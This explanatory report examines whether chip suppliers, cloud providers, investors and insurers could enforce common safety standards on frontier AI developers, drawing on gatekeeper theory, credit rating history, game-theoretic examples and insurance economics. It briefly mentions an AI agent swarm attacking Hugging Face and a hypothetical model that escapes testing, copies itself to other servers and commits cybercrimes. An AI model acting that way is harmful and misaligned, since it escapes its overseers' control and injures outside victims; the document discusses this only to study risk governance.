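# Enforcing common AI safety standards through investors, insurers and compute providers

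## Why third parties might stand in for an agreement between rivals

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The handful of them includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They compete for customers, staff and money. They also do expensive safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, guarding them against theft and monitoring them while they run. After a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

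No developer can make its rivals bear the same safety costs. But the rivals buy from the same few chipmakers and cloud companies, and they seek funding and insurance in the same markets. Any of these third parties could in principle require developers to meet a safety condition on testing, security, audits or release before it provides chips, computing, funding or insurance. If every developer had to meet the same condition to buy from the same supplier, the result would resemble an agreement between them.

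### Why a willing developer holds back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook on catastrophic risks, shows the difficulty. In 2023 the company promised to halt work on models that crossed certain risk thresholds. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases in which a competitor has already released a similar system, as City AM reported in *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from a stricter list that it recommends to the whole industry. It has also adopted commitments aimed at keeping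 to the stricter list where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. This comes close to saying that the company would accept the stricter rules only if its competitors did too.

OpenAI has taken a similar position. The 2025 version of its safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). More recently, it has called for common capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing adequate safeguards, so that cautious companies are not left at a commercial disadvantage (RBC-Ukraine, *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*). Employees of frontier companies appear to agree, and 1,171 of them wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

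All of this comes from interested parties, and a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has a reason to blame its competitors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

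Competitive pressure is not absolute. OpenAI says it suspended training and testing of its most powerful models in September 2026 despite the competitive disadvantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an opposing pressure, which he calls the race to the top. In his account, job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers this force very strong, though he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". A hiring advantage may well be enough to justify publishing a risk report, but it is much less clear that it would justify months of delay.

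Two further problems would remain even if rivals felt no urge to race. First, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on people outside the company that built the system, so the company has too little reason to prevent them. Second, buyers have trouble telling careful developers from careless ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that responsible developers bear higher costs, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money.

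Developers could agree on common safety standards among themselves, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a company cannot credibly promise to keep up its standards without outside enforcement. Competition law may also be an obstacle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for developers in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

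### What every developer needs

Companies that train frontier models depend on a long chain of suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on modern chips. Its customers include foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the leading foundry and also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working part. Nvidia is the main designer of accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, and sells them with widely used software. AMD is its main competitor on the open market. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install accelerators in data centres and rent them out. Chips and data-centre capacity are together called compute.

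*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) follows an accelerator along this route and adds suppliers little known outside the industry, such as Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, which make silicon wafers. A chipmaker needs every essential class of machine, so several firms along the chain could each stop production.

Developers need capital to pay for compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing very large share offerings, although OpenAI has put its own off for this year. Insurance differs from these inputs because a developer can train a model without it. A developer needs cover only if its directors, its customers or the law insist on it. Insurers find frontier AI novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some exclude AI-related harms from their cover. Those insurers cannot enforce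 a safety standard by threatening to withhold cover for such harms.

A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain controlled by so few firms that their refusal to supply is hard to get round. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that concentration rises steeply towards the start of the chain. On an index where a monopoly scores 10,000, cloud services score 1,410, advanced packaging 8,100 and ASML's machines 10,000. The cloud figure covers cloud infrastructure of every kind, so it may overstate developers' freedom to choose between providers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), citing the OECD, notes that overall market shares can understate dependence on inputs that are difficult to replace.

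A third party needs a way to influence individual developers, as well as a concentrated market. ASML has a monopoly, but it sells to chipmakers, so it could impose a condition on a single developer only if TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud providers all passed that condition on to their customers. A cloud provider has a much smaller market share, but it can close a single customer's account.

### Four ways of acting

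A third party can refuse to supply a developer, set contract conditions such as an outside audit before each release, monitor what the developer does, or charge more for risk through a higher premium or a higher cost of capital. Insurers might do all four. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, predicts that they will become private regulators that audit AI systems themselves and refuse cover, or charge prohibitive premiums, for demonstrably unsafe designs. But insurers currently struggle to price AI risks at all, according to the same paper, because the systems are so opaque.

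None of the four does much by itself. A condition that nobody checks is no stronger than a promise. Monitoring produces valuable information, but a developer can tolerate bad reports if the monitor has nothing to withhold. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have an employee's level of access and verify its safety practices, and OpenAI has said it will follow. Amodei regards this as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators have no chips or money to withhold, but a supplier that trusted their findings would.

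Refusing to supply an input also has a different effect from raising its price. Akimitsu shows that a rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 1% of the cost, doubling its price makes the product only about 1% more expensive, but if the input is unavailable, the product can't be made. By the same arithmetic, an insurance surcharge that is tiny compared with a developer's spending on compute will probably change little.

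Some developers may not respond to price. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a hypothetical idealistic founder who does not mind operating at a loss, believes he has solved the problem of aligning superhuman AI with human values, and releases his system despite all warnings. A lack of chips might stop him, though a surcharge would not.

Third parties can do any of these things voluntarily or under a legal duty. A cloud provider that chooses to refuse a customer can act without waiting for a legislature, but it loses the sale, possibly to a competitor, and can later reverse its decision. Under a legal duty, every supplier the law covers has to refuse, and none needs to justify the lost revenue to its shareholders. US export controls on chipmaking equipment work this way, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites them as an example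 of how governments can already use the concentration of the supply chain. The two approaches can also be combined. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* defends a law that would require frontier developers to carry insurance, with insurers doing much of the supervising.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to do their safety work or skip it. The numbers are illustrative and stand for profit in any unit.

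| | B is careful | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A skips** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A gains 2 by skipping (8 instead of 6). If B skips, A gains 1 by skipping too (3 instead of 2). So A skips whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 6. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives a reason to think that real rivals would also be better off if both were careful. It argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would make the public lose trust in the whole industry.

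If both developers use the same supplier, it can detect skipping with probability *q* and then refuse service, which makes the skipper lose *L*. The expected loss from skipping is then *qL*. Care is the better choice in both cases only if this loss exceeds the larger of the two gains, so *qL* must be greater than 2. If *L* is 5, the supplier has to catch more than 40% of skipping.

If the threat is weaker, with *qL* between 1 and 2, a developer does better by being careful when its rival skips, but by skipping when its rival is careful. The likely outcome is one careful developer and one careless one. That is not much of an improvement for a catastrophic risk, since a single careless developer may be enough to cause the harm.

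So far the developer has had no other supplier. Suppose it can now switch to another at a cost of 3, counting both money and delay. A refusal then costs it at most 3 instead of 5, so *L* falls to 3. With *q* at 0.5, the expected loss drops from 2.5, which was enough to deter the developer, to 1.5, which is not. The supplier would have to raise its detection rate above two thirds to restore the deterrent, and if switching cost less than 2, even certain detection would not deter the developer.

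In the chapters of evidence on AI supply, leverage means the loss a third party can impose on a developer by refusing to deal with it, limited by the developer's cost of finding a substitute. Even a very large firm has little leverage if the developer can easily replace it. The firm regains leverage if the alternative supplier applies the same condition, because the developer then gains nothing by switching. But suppliers that agree on such terms together may face competition law problems themselves.

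The example also assumes that the supplier wants to enforce the rule. The table gives some reason to think it might. An investor with equal stakes in both developers shares in a total payoff of 12 when both are careful, 10 when one skips and 6 when both do, so it should prefer that both be careful. An investor in A alone would prefer A to skip. A cloud provider would lose money by turning away one of its largest customers, and a developer that knows this may not believe the provider would do it. The table leaves out the public, who would bear much of the harm.

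The evidence needs to show whether any supplier, funder or insurer is able and willing to make taking care the better choice for every frontier developer. That third party would have to detect skipped safety work often enough and impose a large enough loss, even after the developer had looked for substitutes. Theory describes when outside enforcement works, and the histories of web browsers, project lending and insurance include cases where outsiders tried it. Contracts, filings and the parties' conduct so far help show who depends on whom in AI. The law limits what third parties may demand, especially when they act together.

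## Theory of intermediaries that enforce rules

The supplier in the worked example set the rule, watched both developers and punished any skipping it found. Most real regulation splits these three jobs between several organisations. Legal scholars and political scientists have studied the results in finance, food safety and the internet, and their work explains much about when outsiders enforce a rule properly and when they only appear to.

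### Regulator, intermediary and target

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, describe regulation using a regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model. The regulator makes a rule, the target has to follow it, and the intermediary helps to change the target's behaviour. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has a limited number of inspectors for imported food, so private auditors do some of the monitoring and other independent bodies accredit the auditors. The regulator can also be private. The Marine Stewardship Council, for instance, publishes a voluntary standard for fisheries, and independent auditors certify the fisheries that meet it.

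Regulators use intermediaries that have something they lack, such as staff and access to regulated firms' premises, technical knowledge, enough independence to make findings believable, or the trust of the firms and the public. These advantages are specific to a setting, so an auditor that knows the food industry well may be of little use elsewhere. Intermediaries explain vague rules, monitor compliance and sometimes punish breaches by publicising them or withdrawing a label. They also tell the regulator which rules work badly, which gives them some influence over later versions of the rules.

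Abbott and his co-authors use the word capture for a situation in which one party dominates another and keeps it from doing its regulatory job freely. A target can most easily capture an intermediary when the target pays for the audits and can choose between competing auditors, since a strict auditor may lose the work. An industry can also set up a friendly association to do the checking and then use it to influence the regulator. Accreditation does not always catch bad auditors. Accredited private auditors had certified a factory in Karachi shortly before it caught fire in 2012.

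Intermediaries also have their own interests. Inspection firms prefer reviewing documents to visiting sites because it costs less and gives more consistent results. They also urge regulators to write rules that they can check on paper. A firm that audited AI developers would have the same reasons to prefer a standard that required it to review written policies over one that required it to test models. The regulator can also be at fault if it appoints an intermediary mainly to appear active.

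An intermediary can make capture harder as well as easier. A target that wants lenient treatment has to win over two organisations, which may be watching each other. But if several intermediaries compete for its business, it may need to win over only one of them. *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), by the same three scholars, stresses how much depends on who selects the intermediary.

### Kraakman's four conditions

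A gatekeeper is an intermediary that can stop misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs, such as an auditor's signature. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such parties liable for misconduct of which they are neither the main authors nor the main beneficiaries. He gave four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*:

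1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty would deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private reason to act.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

There is little point in making a supplier enforce rules if a fine would deter the wrongdoer. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) thinks that policymakers wary of new liability may never accept the case for gatekeeper liability. It comes on top of the liability of the offending company and its staff, so its defenders have to show that the combination deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives. This looks easier to show for the largest AI harms, because a fine does little to deter a company that would go bankrupt anyway,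 or the idealistic founder described earlier. An ordinary fine may well be enough to deter a privacy breach.

The requirement that private incentives be weak makes sense only for a legal duty. If gatekeepers already had good reason to act, compelling them would add little except cost. A voluntary scheme needs strong private incentives, because gatekeepers will act only out of their own interest. Chipmakers, investors and insurers can therefore begin without a new law if they have strong reasons of their own to insist on safety. Otherwise, their power will make little difference until a law obliges them to use it.

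Kraakman's phrase "can and will" contains two separate requirements. A gatekeeper's willingness depends on its own incentives, but its ability depends largely on whether the wrongdoer can find an alternative. Zittrain gives an example of a gatekeeper that lost this ability. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. The ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software, because users no longer needed Grokster and the newest file-sharing networks often had no central service to shut down.

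Detecting misconduct burdens the gatekeeper and, as Kraakman recognised, third parties who have done nothing wrong. A badly drafted rule can also discourage gatekeepers from looking for it. In 1991 an American court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor, like a bookseller, and it escaped liability for an allegedly defamatory newsletter. Four years later another court held its competitor Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher, because Prodigy presented itself as a family service and screened users' posts. The court accepted that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the decision in 1996. A supplier that reviewed developers' safety work would have the same reason to stop if the review made it liable for whatever it missed.

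How much a gatekeeper must detect depends on its role. In Kraakman's scheme, a whistleblower reports suspected misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer turns people away based on simple criteria, and a chaperone uses a long relationship with a client to monitor and influence it closely. A chip supplier could act as a bouncer by refusing any developer without a valid audit certificate. To judge the quality of the developer's safety work, it would need to act more like a chaperone, which takes expertise and access it may not have.

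Whistleblowing looks less burdensome, but it is hard to decide how much immunity to give those who report. Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, based on rules against money laundering, under which lawyers, banks and accountants would report suspicions about their clients to a regulator and receive immunity in return. If the immunity is narrow, a bank that reports a suspicion still has to investigate and may face greater liability, because it has admitted seeing a warning sign. With broad immunity, the bank can stop investigating once it has filed its report. Tuch still supports the proposal, and adds that gatekeepers working on the same transaction should share information, since none of them may suspect anything until they combine what they know. The same would probably be true of AI, where a cloud provider, an investor and an insurer would each see a different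 part of a developer's business.

### Hubs that can watch and cut off

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) draw on the study of networks to offer an explanation of how a firm becomes hard to avoid, which Kraakman's conditions do not cover. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. New nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. Many services also become more valuable as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn more from the business that passes through them, which attracts more partners. Eventually a few hubs handle most of the traffic, and a challenger has to persuade many users to move at the same time.

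States with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. They can also deny an adversary access to the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. In terms of the worked example, the panopticon effect raises *q*, the probability of detection, and the chokepoint effect raises *L*, the loss from refusal.

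To both collect information through a hub on its territory and cut others off from it, a state needs the right legal authority and institutions. The US and its allies have these in financial messaging, which carries instructions between banks, and can make its operators do both. In internet communications, the US can demand information but lacks domestic institutions that would let it order other countries' exclusion. Farrell and Newman therefore expect both effects in finance, as long as the allies agree, but only the panopticon effect, the gathering of information, on the internet. Similarly, a state may be able to use a hub to monitor AI developers but not to stop them, if the law allows only monitoring.

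Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, theorists of economic interdependence, had expected networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided as gaps between them filled. Farrell and Newman reply that established networks resist change in the short to medium term but may change later. They exclude commodity markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure from their argument. Their detailed cases are finance and the internet, and they claim only anecdotal evidence of a similar process in global supply chains. A chip foundry's position depends more on manufacturing skill and scale than on its number of connections, so their argument about how hubs form only partly applies to chips. Their point that hubs can be used to monitor others and cut them off applies wherever everyone has to go through the same firm.

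In Farrell and Newman's account of weaponized interdependence, companies build hubs for profit, and states later use them for coercion. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term more broadly, so that any "actor" in the right position can exploit interdependence. A company would qualify, although it would itself lose the sale when it refused a customer.

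*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) describes how American regulators already make large firms police the businesses they deal with. These firms must reserve a right of inspection in their contracts and must pressure or punish business partners that break the rules. This lets regulators with small budgets draw on the resources of large firms. Van Loo warns that a poorly designed duty will create a large area of "unaccountable authority". A cloud provider's contracts could include similar terms, such as a safety condition and a right to audit, but without a public mandate the provider could choose not to enforce them.

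### The failure of credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies publish letter grades for how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck 2017) traces how American regulators came to depend on these agencies. Regulators wanted stricter requirements for riskier investments but lacked the staff to measure the risk, so they wrote the agencies' grades into their rules. By 2004, at least eight federal statutes, about fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations referred to ratings. Moody's, S&P and Fitch had 95% of the world market. Borrowers needed their grades to raise money on reasonable terms, which gave the agencies considerable leverage.

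Since the 1970s, borrowers rather than investors had paid credit rating agencies for ratings, and these fees made up roughly 80% to 95% of the agencies' income. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies greatly underestimated the risk of complex securities built on mortgages, and their generous ratings helped to spread the losses.

The agencies argued that leniency would damage the reputation their business depended on. Kruck answers that concern for reputation restrains a firm only if its customers can go elsewhere, and three firms held nearly the whole market. Official recognition made this worse by protecting those firms from competitors. It also meant that borrowers needed a rating to satisfy the rules, whether or not the rating was accurate. But more competition might not have helped, because agencies paid by borrowers could have competed by being even more lenient.

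Payment by borrowers cannot fully explain the agencies' leniency, because borrowers had been paying them for about three decades before the crash. Kruck also points to the agencies' flawed and opaque methods and their limited legal responsibility for their ratings. His article is a narrative of one industry, so it cannot establish how much each cause contributed, but it shows that an intermediary can have a strong market position and real expertise and still be lenient.

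Removing the agencies from the rules was very hard. In early 2010 the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still contained about 2,000 references to credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that year, gave federal regulators one year to replace the references in their own rules. By the end of 2016 they had effectively carried out only a minority of the act's requirements on ratings. None of the substitutes was attractive. Earlier rules that ignored differences in risk had encouraged banks to buy riskier assets, and a government rating agency would have been expensive and short of expertise. Regulators often let banks use their own internal ratings instead, which made the banks, the targets of the rules, their own intermediaries. Moody's revenue, meanwhile, rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015.

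Kruck predicts from this that an intermediary becomes harder to dislodge the more power it had at the start, the more authority the regulator transfers to it and the longer the regulator relies on it. Large chipmakers and cloud providers would start with a lot of power, so a government that made a few of them the official enforcers of AI safety might find it very difficult to take the job away again.

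### Enforcement without a regulator

The regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model covers every form of regulation, whether or not a state is involved, according to The ANNALS (2017), the journal that published it. But a supplier that imposes a safety condition on its own initiative is both regulator and intermediary, which changes its incentives.

The main difference is that nobody penalises the supplier for serving a developer that breaks the rule. As an illustration, suppose the developer brings the supplier a profit of 10, and the supplier could earn 7 by selling the same goods to someone else. Refusing the developer then costs it 3. If the only benefit of refusing is a better reputation worth 1, it will keep supplying. Now suppose a law fines suppliers 20 for serving a developer that has broken the rule, and the authorities catch 15% of offenders. The expected fine is 3, so refusing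 brings a total benefit of 4 and costs only 3. A shortage of chips would make refusal easier because the supplier could sell to other buyers. If nobody else wanted the goods, refusing would cost the full 10, and the supplier would keep serving the developer despite the fine.

The threat of a lawsuit may be a weak substitute for a regulator. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) finds that the outside firms American companies hire to check their compliance rarely face litigation, even after huge failures, because several legal doctrines together make them very hard to sue. Company insiders hire these firms and do not necessarily want a strict one that gets in the way of profit. An AI developer choosing its own safety auditor would be in the same position.

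*Intermediaries Revisited* (2011) reports that private certifiers have often organised as nonprofits or as mutuals, which their members own, so that they gain less from careless work. These forms are common among the most successful certifiers of ethical consumer goods, but certifiers in finance have largely abandoned them. The article also warns that regulation can make certifiers worse if it removes the profits that motivate them to invest in accuracy. Chipmakers and venture investors are unlikely to become nonprofits, but they could supply chips or money only to companies certified by a nonprofit.

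Private enforcers also raise a problem of accountability. Laidlaw (2010) observes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that private gatekeepers have no general duty to serve the public and are not subject to the norms of public service. A developer can usually go to court if a government agency refuses it a licence, but may have only its contract to rely on if a supplier refuses it chips under a private safety policy. The public has no contract to rely on if the supplier ignores that policy.

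### Six questions for a would-be enforcer

None of these authors offers a complete test for third parties in the AI industry. The six questions below combine their work with the arithmetic of the worked example.

1. Is the party hard to replace? Kraakman's concern with market alternatives belongs here, as do Farrell and Newman's hubs.
2. Can it see compliance? A supplier may know exactly how much a developer buys and still have no idea whether it tested its latest model.
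3. Does it gain by enforcing? The gain could be a fine avoided, fewer insurance claims or a safer investment. Rating agencies gained more, at least in the short run, from being lenient.
4. Can it afford to refuse? An enforcer can want safer customers in general and still be unable to give up its largest one.
5. Do its competitors apply the same rule? If they do not, a refused developer can switch.
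6. Is the standard clear and the enforcer answerable? A vague standard is easy to evade and easy to abuse. Someone also has to be able to challenge the enforcer, both when it refuses unfairly and when it fails to refuse.

Counting the favourable answers is a poor way to judge an intermediary. Rating agencies were very hard to replace and knew a lot about the borrowers they rated, but they had the wrong incentives and were accountable to almost no one. The answers also affect each other. A rule shared by competitors, for example, lowers the cost of refusing a developer, because the enforcer is less likely to lose the business to one of them. On the other hand, the parties that are hardest to replace are also the hardest to hold to account, and those that know a developer best often depend on its money.

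An independent evaluator could fill the gap in a chipmaker's knowledge, but one paid by the developer would bring back the rating agencies' problem.

The theory gives no quantities. Kraakman sets no threshold for "reasonable cost", and Farrell and Newman do not estimate how long a developer would need to replace a cloud provider. These works also do not establish how often intermediaries succeed, since a scandal on the scale of 2008 attracts far more study than an auditor who quietly stops a fraud. Most of the works deal with misconduct that the law already defines, such as fraud or defamation. Frontier developers and their critics still disagree about how much testing is enough, so an enforcer in AI would have to choose a standard before it could detect a breach.

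## Economic models of insurers as safety enforcers

Insurers have a reason to enforce safety that credit rating agencies lacked, because they pay when a customer causes harm. But customers may take less care because the insurer pays. Economists use models of insurance to study when insurers' enforcement outweighs this loss of care, starting with how liability affects an uninsured firm.

### How liability should produce care

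Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can take a precaution that costs $0.3 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss (probability times size) falls from $2 billion to $1 billion a year. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. This one meets that test, since society spends $0.3 billion a year to avoid $1 billion in expected losses.

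Suppose a precaution costing $0.3 billion would cut the chance of an accident that causes $200 billion of harm from 1% to 0.5%. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would take the precaution, because its expected loss would fall by $1 billion. But a developer with assets of $20 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected loss falls only from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion, and it skips the precaution. If the accident happens, victims and taxpayers bear the remaining $180 billion.

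Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, points out that judgment-proof parties take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often. A judgment-proof AI developer might test its models less and release more of them than it would if it had to pay for the harm they caused. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect among firms facing environmental liabilities.

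The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing, so taking the precaution removes its whole expected loss of $0.2 billion. That is still not enough to make this developer take the precaution, but a firm with more than $30 billion of assets would, compared with $60 billion under strict liability. However, courts tend to judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, so if every developer skipped the precaution, a court might not consider any of them negligent.

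### Racing, overconfidence and bailouts

Bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. If they stand to lose a business worth $100 billion, the precaution saves them $0.5 billion a year and is worth taking, even if the company owns little that a court could seize. This matters for AI developers, whose value lies mostly in software, staff and expected growth.

But competition can also destroy a company. Suppose the time spent on the precaution adds one percentage point to the yearly chance that a rival drives the developer out of business. This added risk costs the owners an expected $1 billion a year, twice what the precaution saves them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, many AI start-ups are likely to be in this position, because they lose money quickly and have promised their investors rapid growth.

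Overconfidence would weaken the incentive liability creates, even for a company rich enough to pay every claim. A founder who thinks the accident is ten times less likely than it is will expect the precaution to save $0.1 billion a year instead of $1 billion. People have few chances to correct such mistakes when disasters are rare. The company most willing to race ahead is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

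Expected bailouts have a similar effect. A government may be unable to let an important industry collapse, or to leave victims without help, and a firm that knows this has less to lose. If the $20 billion developer expected a rescue that preserved half its assets, its saving from the precaution would drop from $0.1 billion to $0.05 billion. It is unclear how much this matters for AI. Such help appears to have been quite limited after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, and a government that reacted to an AI disaster with harsh regulation would be less likely to rescue the developer.

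Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommended mandatory insurance partly because developers might be judgment-proof. By the time he wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, he had come to think that other distortions mattered at least as much. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion liability, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might if they raised more money. He also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

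That last point is an appeal to intuition, as Trout acknowledges. His $20 billion figure is an estimate of the most insurers could cover, not of how bad an accident could be. More developers would be judgment-proof against a $200 billion loss. His finding therefore shows that insurance can do little about the judgment-proof problem at the largest companies, but not that the problem is small.

### Trout's model of the net effect

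Insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. This tendency generally grows with the amount of cover. Trout's model compares it with insurers' efforts to counteract it.

In a hypothetical example where 100 is the level of care that would be best for society, racing, overconfidence and the other distortions leave an uninsured developer at 60. Insurance lowers its care to 45 through moral hazard, and the insurer's monitoring and pricing then raise it again. If they add 25 points, the developer ends at 70 and is safer than it was without insurance, but if they add only 10, it ends at 55 and is less safe. Trout calls the first outcome a net regulatory effect. He gives no numbers, so his model helps to organise the question but cannot show whether insurance would make developers safer.

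One implication is that insurers can improve matters only where care was too low to begin with. A developer already at 100 has nothing to gain from their supervision. Severe distortions create room for improvement, but whether insurers use it depends on their tools. Like other third parties, they can refuse a customer, set safety conditions, monitor, or charge more for risk, ideally through premiums that vary with the policyholder's own precautions. They also have tools that suppliers and investors mostly lack or seldom use:

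- deductibles and copayments, which leave the policyholder with part of each loss;
- coaching and private safety codes;
- refusal to pay a claim if the policyholder broke the terms of the policy;
- research into safer technology;
- lobbying for stricter regulation.

Car insurers have promoted safety in several ways. American insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In a study that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average before they signed up, and became 30% safer still under monitoring.

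Insurers can monitor a driver far more easily than they can judge an AI developer's safety work. This is a serious problem because Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees that pricing individual developers' risk will be hard because the technology changes so quickly. His fallback is to base premiums on things easy to check, such as a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems.

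Such premiums would work more like a tax on scale than a safety condition. They would discourage reckless expansion, but a developer that tested its models twice as thoroughly would pay the same. An insurer could reward care directly by requiring specific safeguards before offering cover, which is simpler than estimating how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

Insurers can also reduce their losses without reducing harm. Research on insurance against workplace discrimination claims found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits rather than how to treat their staff better. An AI insurer might similarly advise a developer not to write down its doubts about a model. Partly for this reason, Trout favours strict liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about. But the negligence rule gave the developer in the example a stronger reason to take the precaution. A legislature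 would have to weigh the better incentive that negligence gives judgment-proof firms against the greater scope it leaves for legal manoeuvring.

### Where insurers could do the most good

Trout sorts accidents by size and by victim. Product accidents harm a company's customers, who can take their business elsewhere. AI developers, for instance, have an obvious commercial reason to stop their models from making things up. Research on liability for unsafe products has found mixed effects, so insurers have little to add. He finds the least potential for insurers in product accidents and in small, frequent accidents, from which companies learn quickly.

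He finds the most potential in accidents that harm outsiders and cost more than $100 million, his threshold for a catastrophe. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The victims are not the developer's customers, so they cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere, and its managers are likely to underestimate the risk because such events are so rare.

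Studies of pollution insurance give this some support. According to Trout, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes firms less careful, or at best improves their behaviour slightly. Cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to reduce harm. However, leaking tanks are a much more familiar risk than frontier models, and inspectors know what to look for when they check a tank.

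Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. He finished the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it. The company would benefit if governments came to see insurance as a way to regulate AI, but not all of his conclusions help the company. Start-ups and established insurers had begun to sell AI policies by the end of 2025. These covered small and medium product accidents, where he sees little case for government intervention.

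His argument covers only accidents. A company cannot insure harm it causes on purpose, and insurers struggle to reduce losses when criminals are involved. Some of the worst AI risks, such as a terrorist using a model to help build a biological weapon, combine a developer's carelessness with someone else's crime. Insurers also do badly with harms that take decades to appear, as they did with asbestos, because the firm that took the risk may no longer exist when the claims arrive.

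### The $60 billion threshold

In the worked example, an insurer could in principle make up for the developer's lack of assets. The precaution lowers the yearly chance of a payout by half a percentage point, so it saves the insurer half a percent of the cover it has sold. For that saving to exceed $0.3 billion, the insurer must have sold more than $60 billion of cover.

| Who bears the loss | Amount at stake | Expected yearly saving | More than the $0.3 billion cost? |
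|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $200 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Uninsured developer | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| Insurer with $20 billion of cover | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| Insurer with $60 billion of cover | $60 billion | $0.3 billion | Breaks even |
| Insurer with $100 billion of cover | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |

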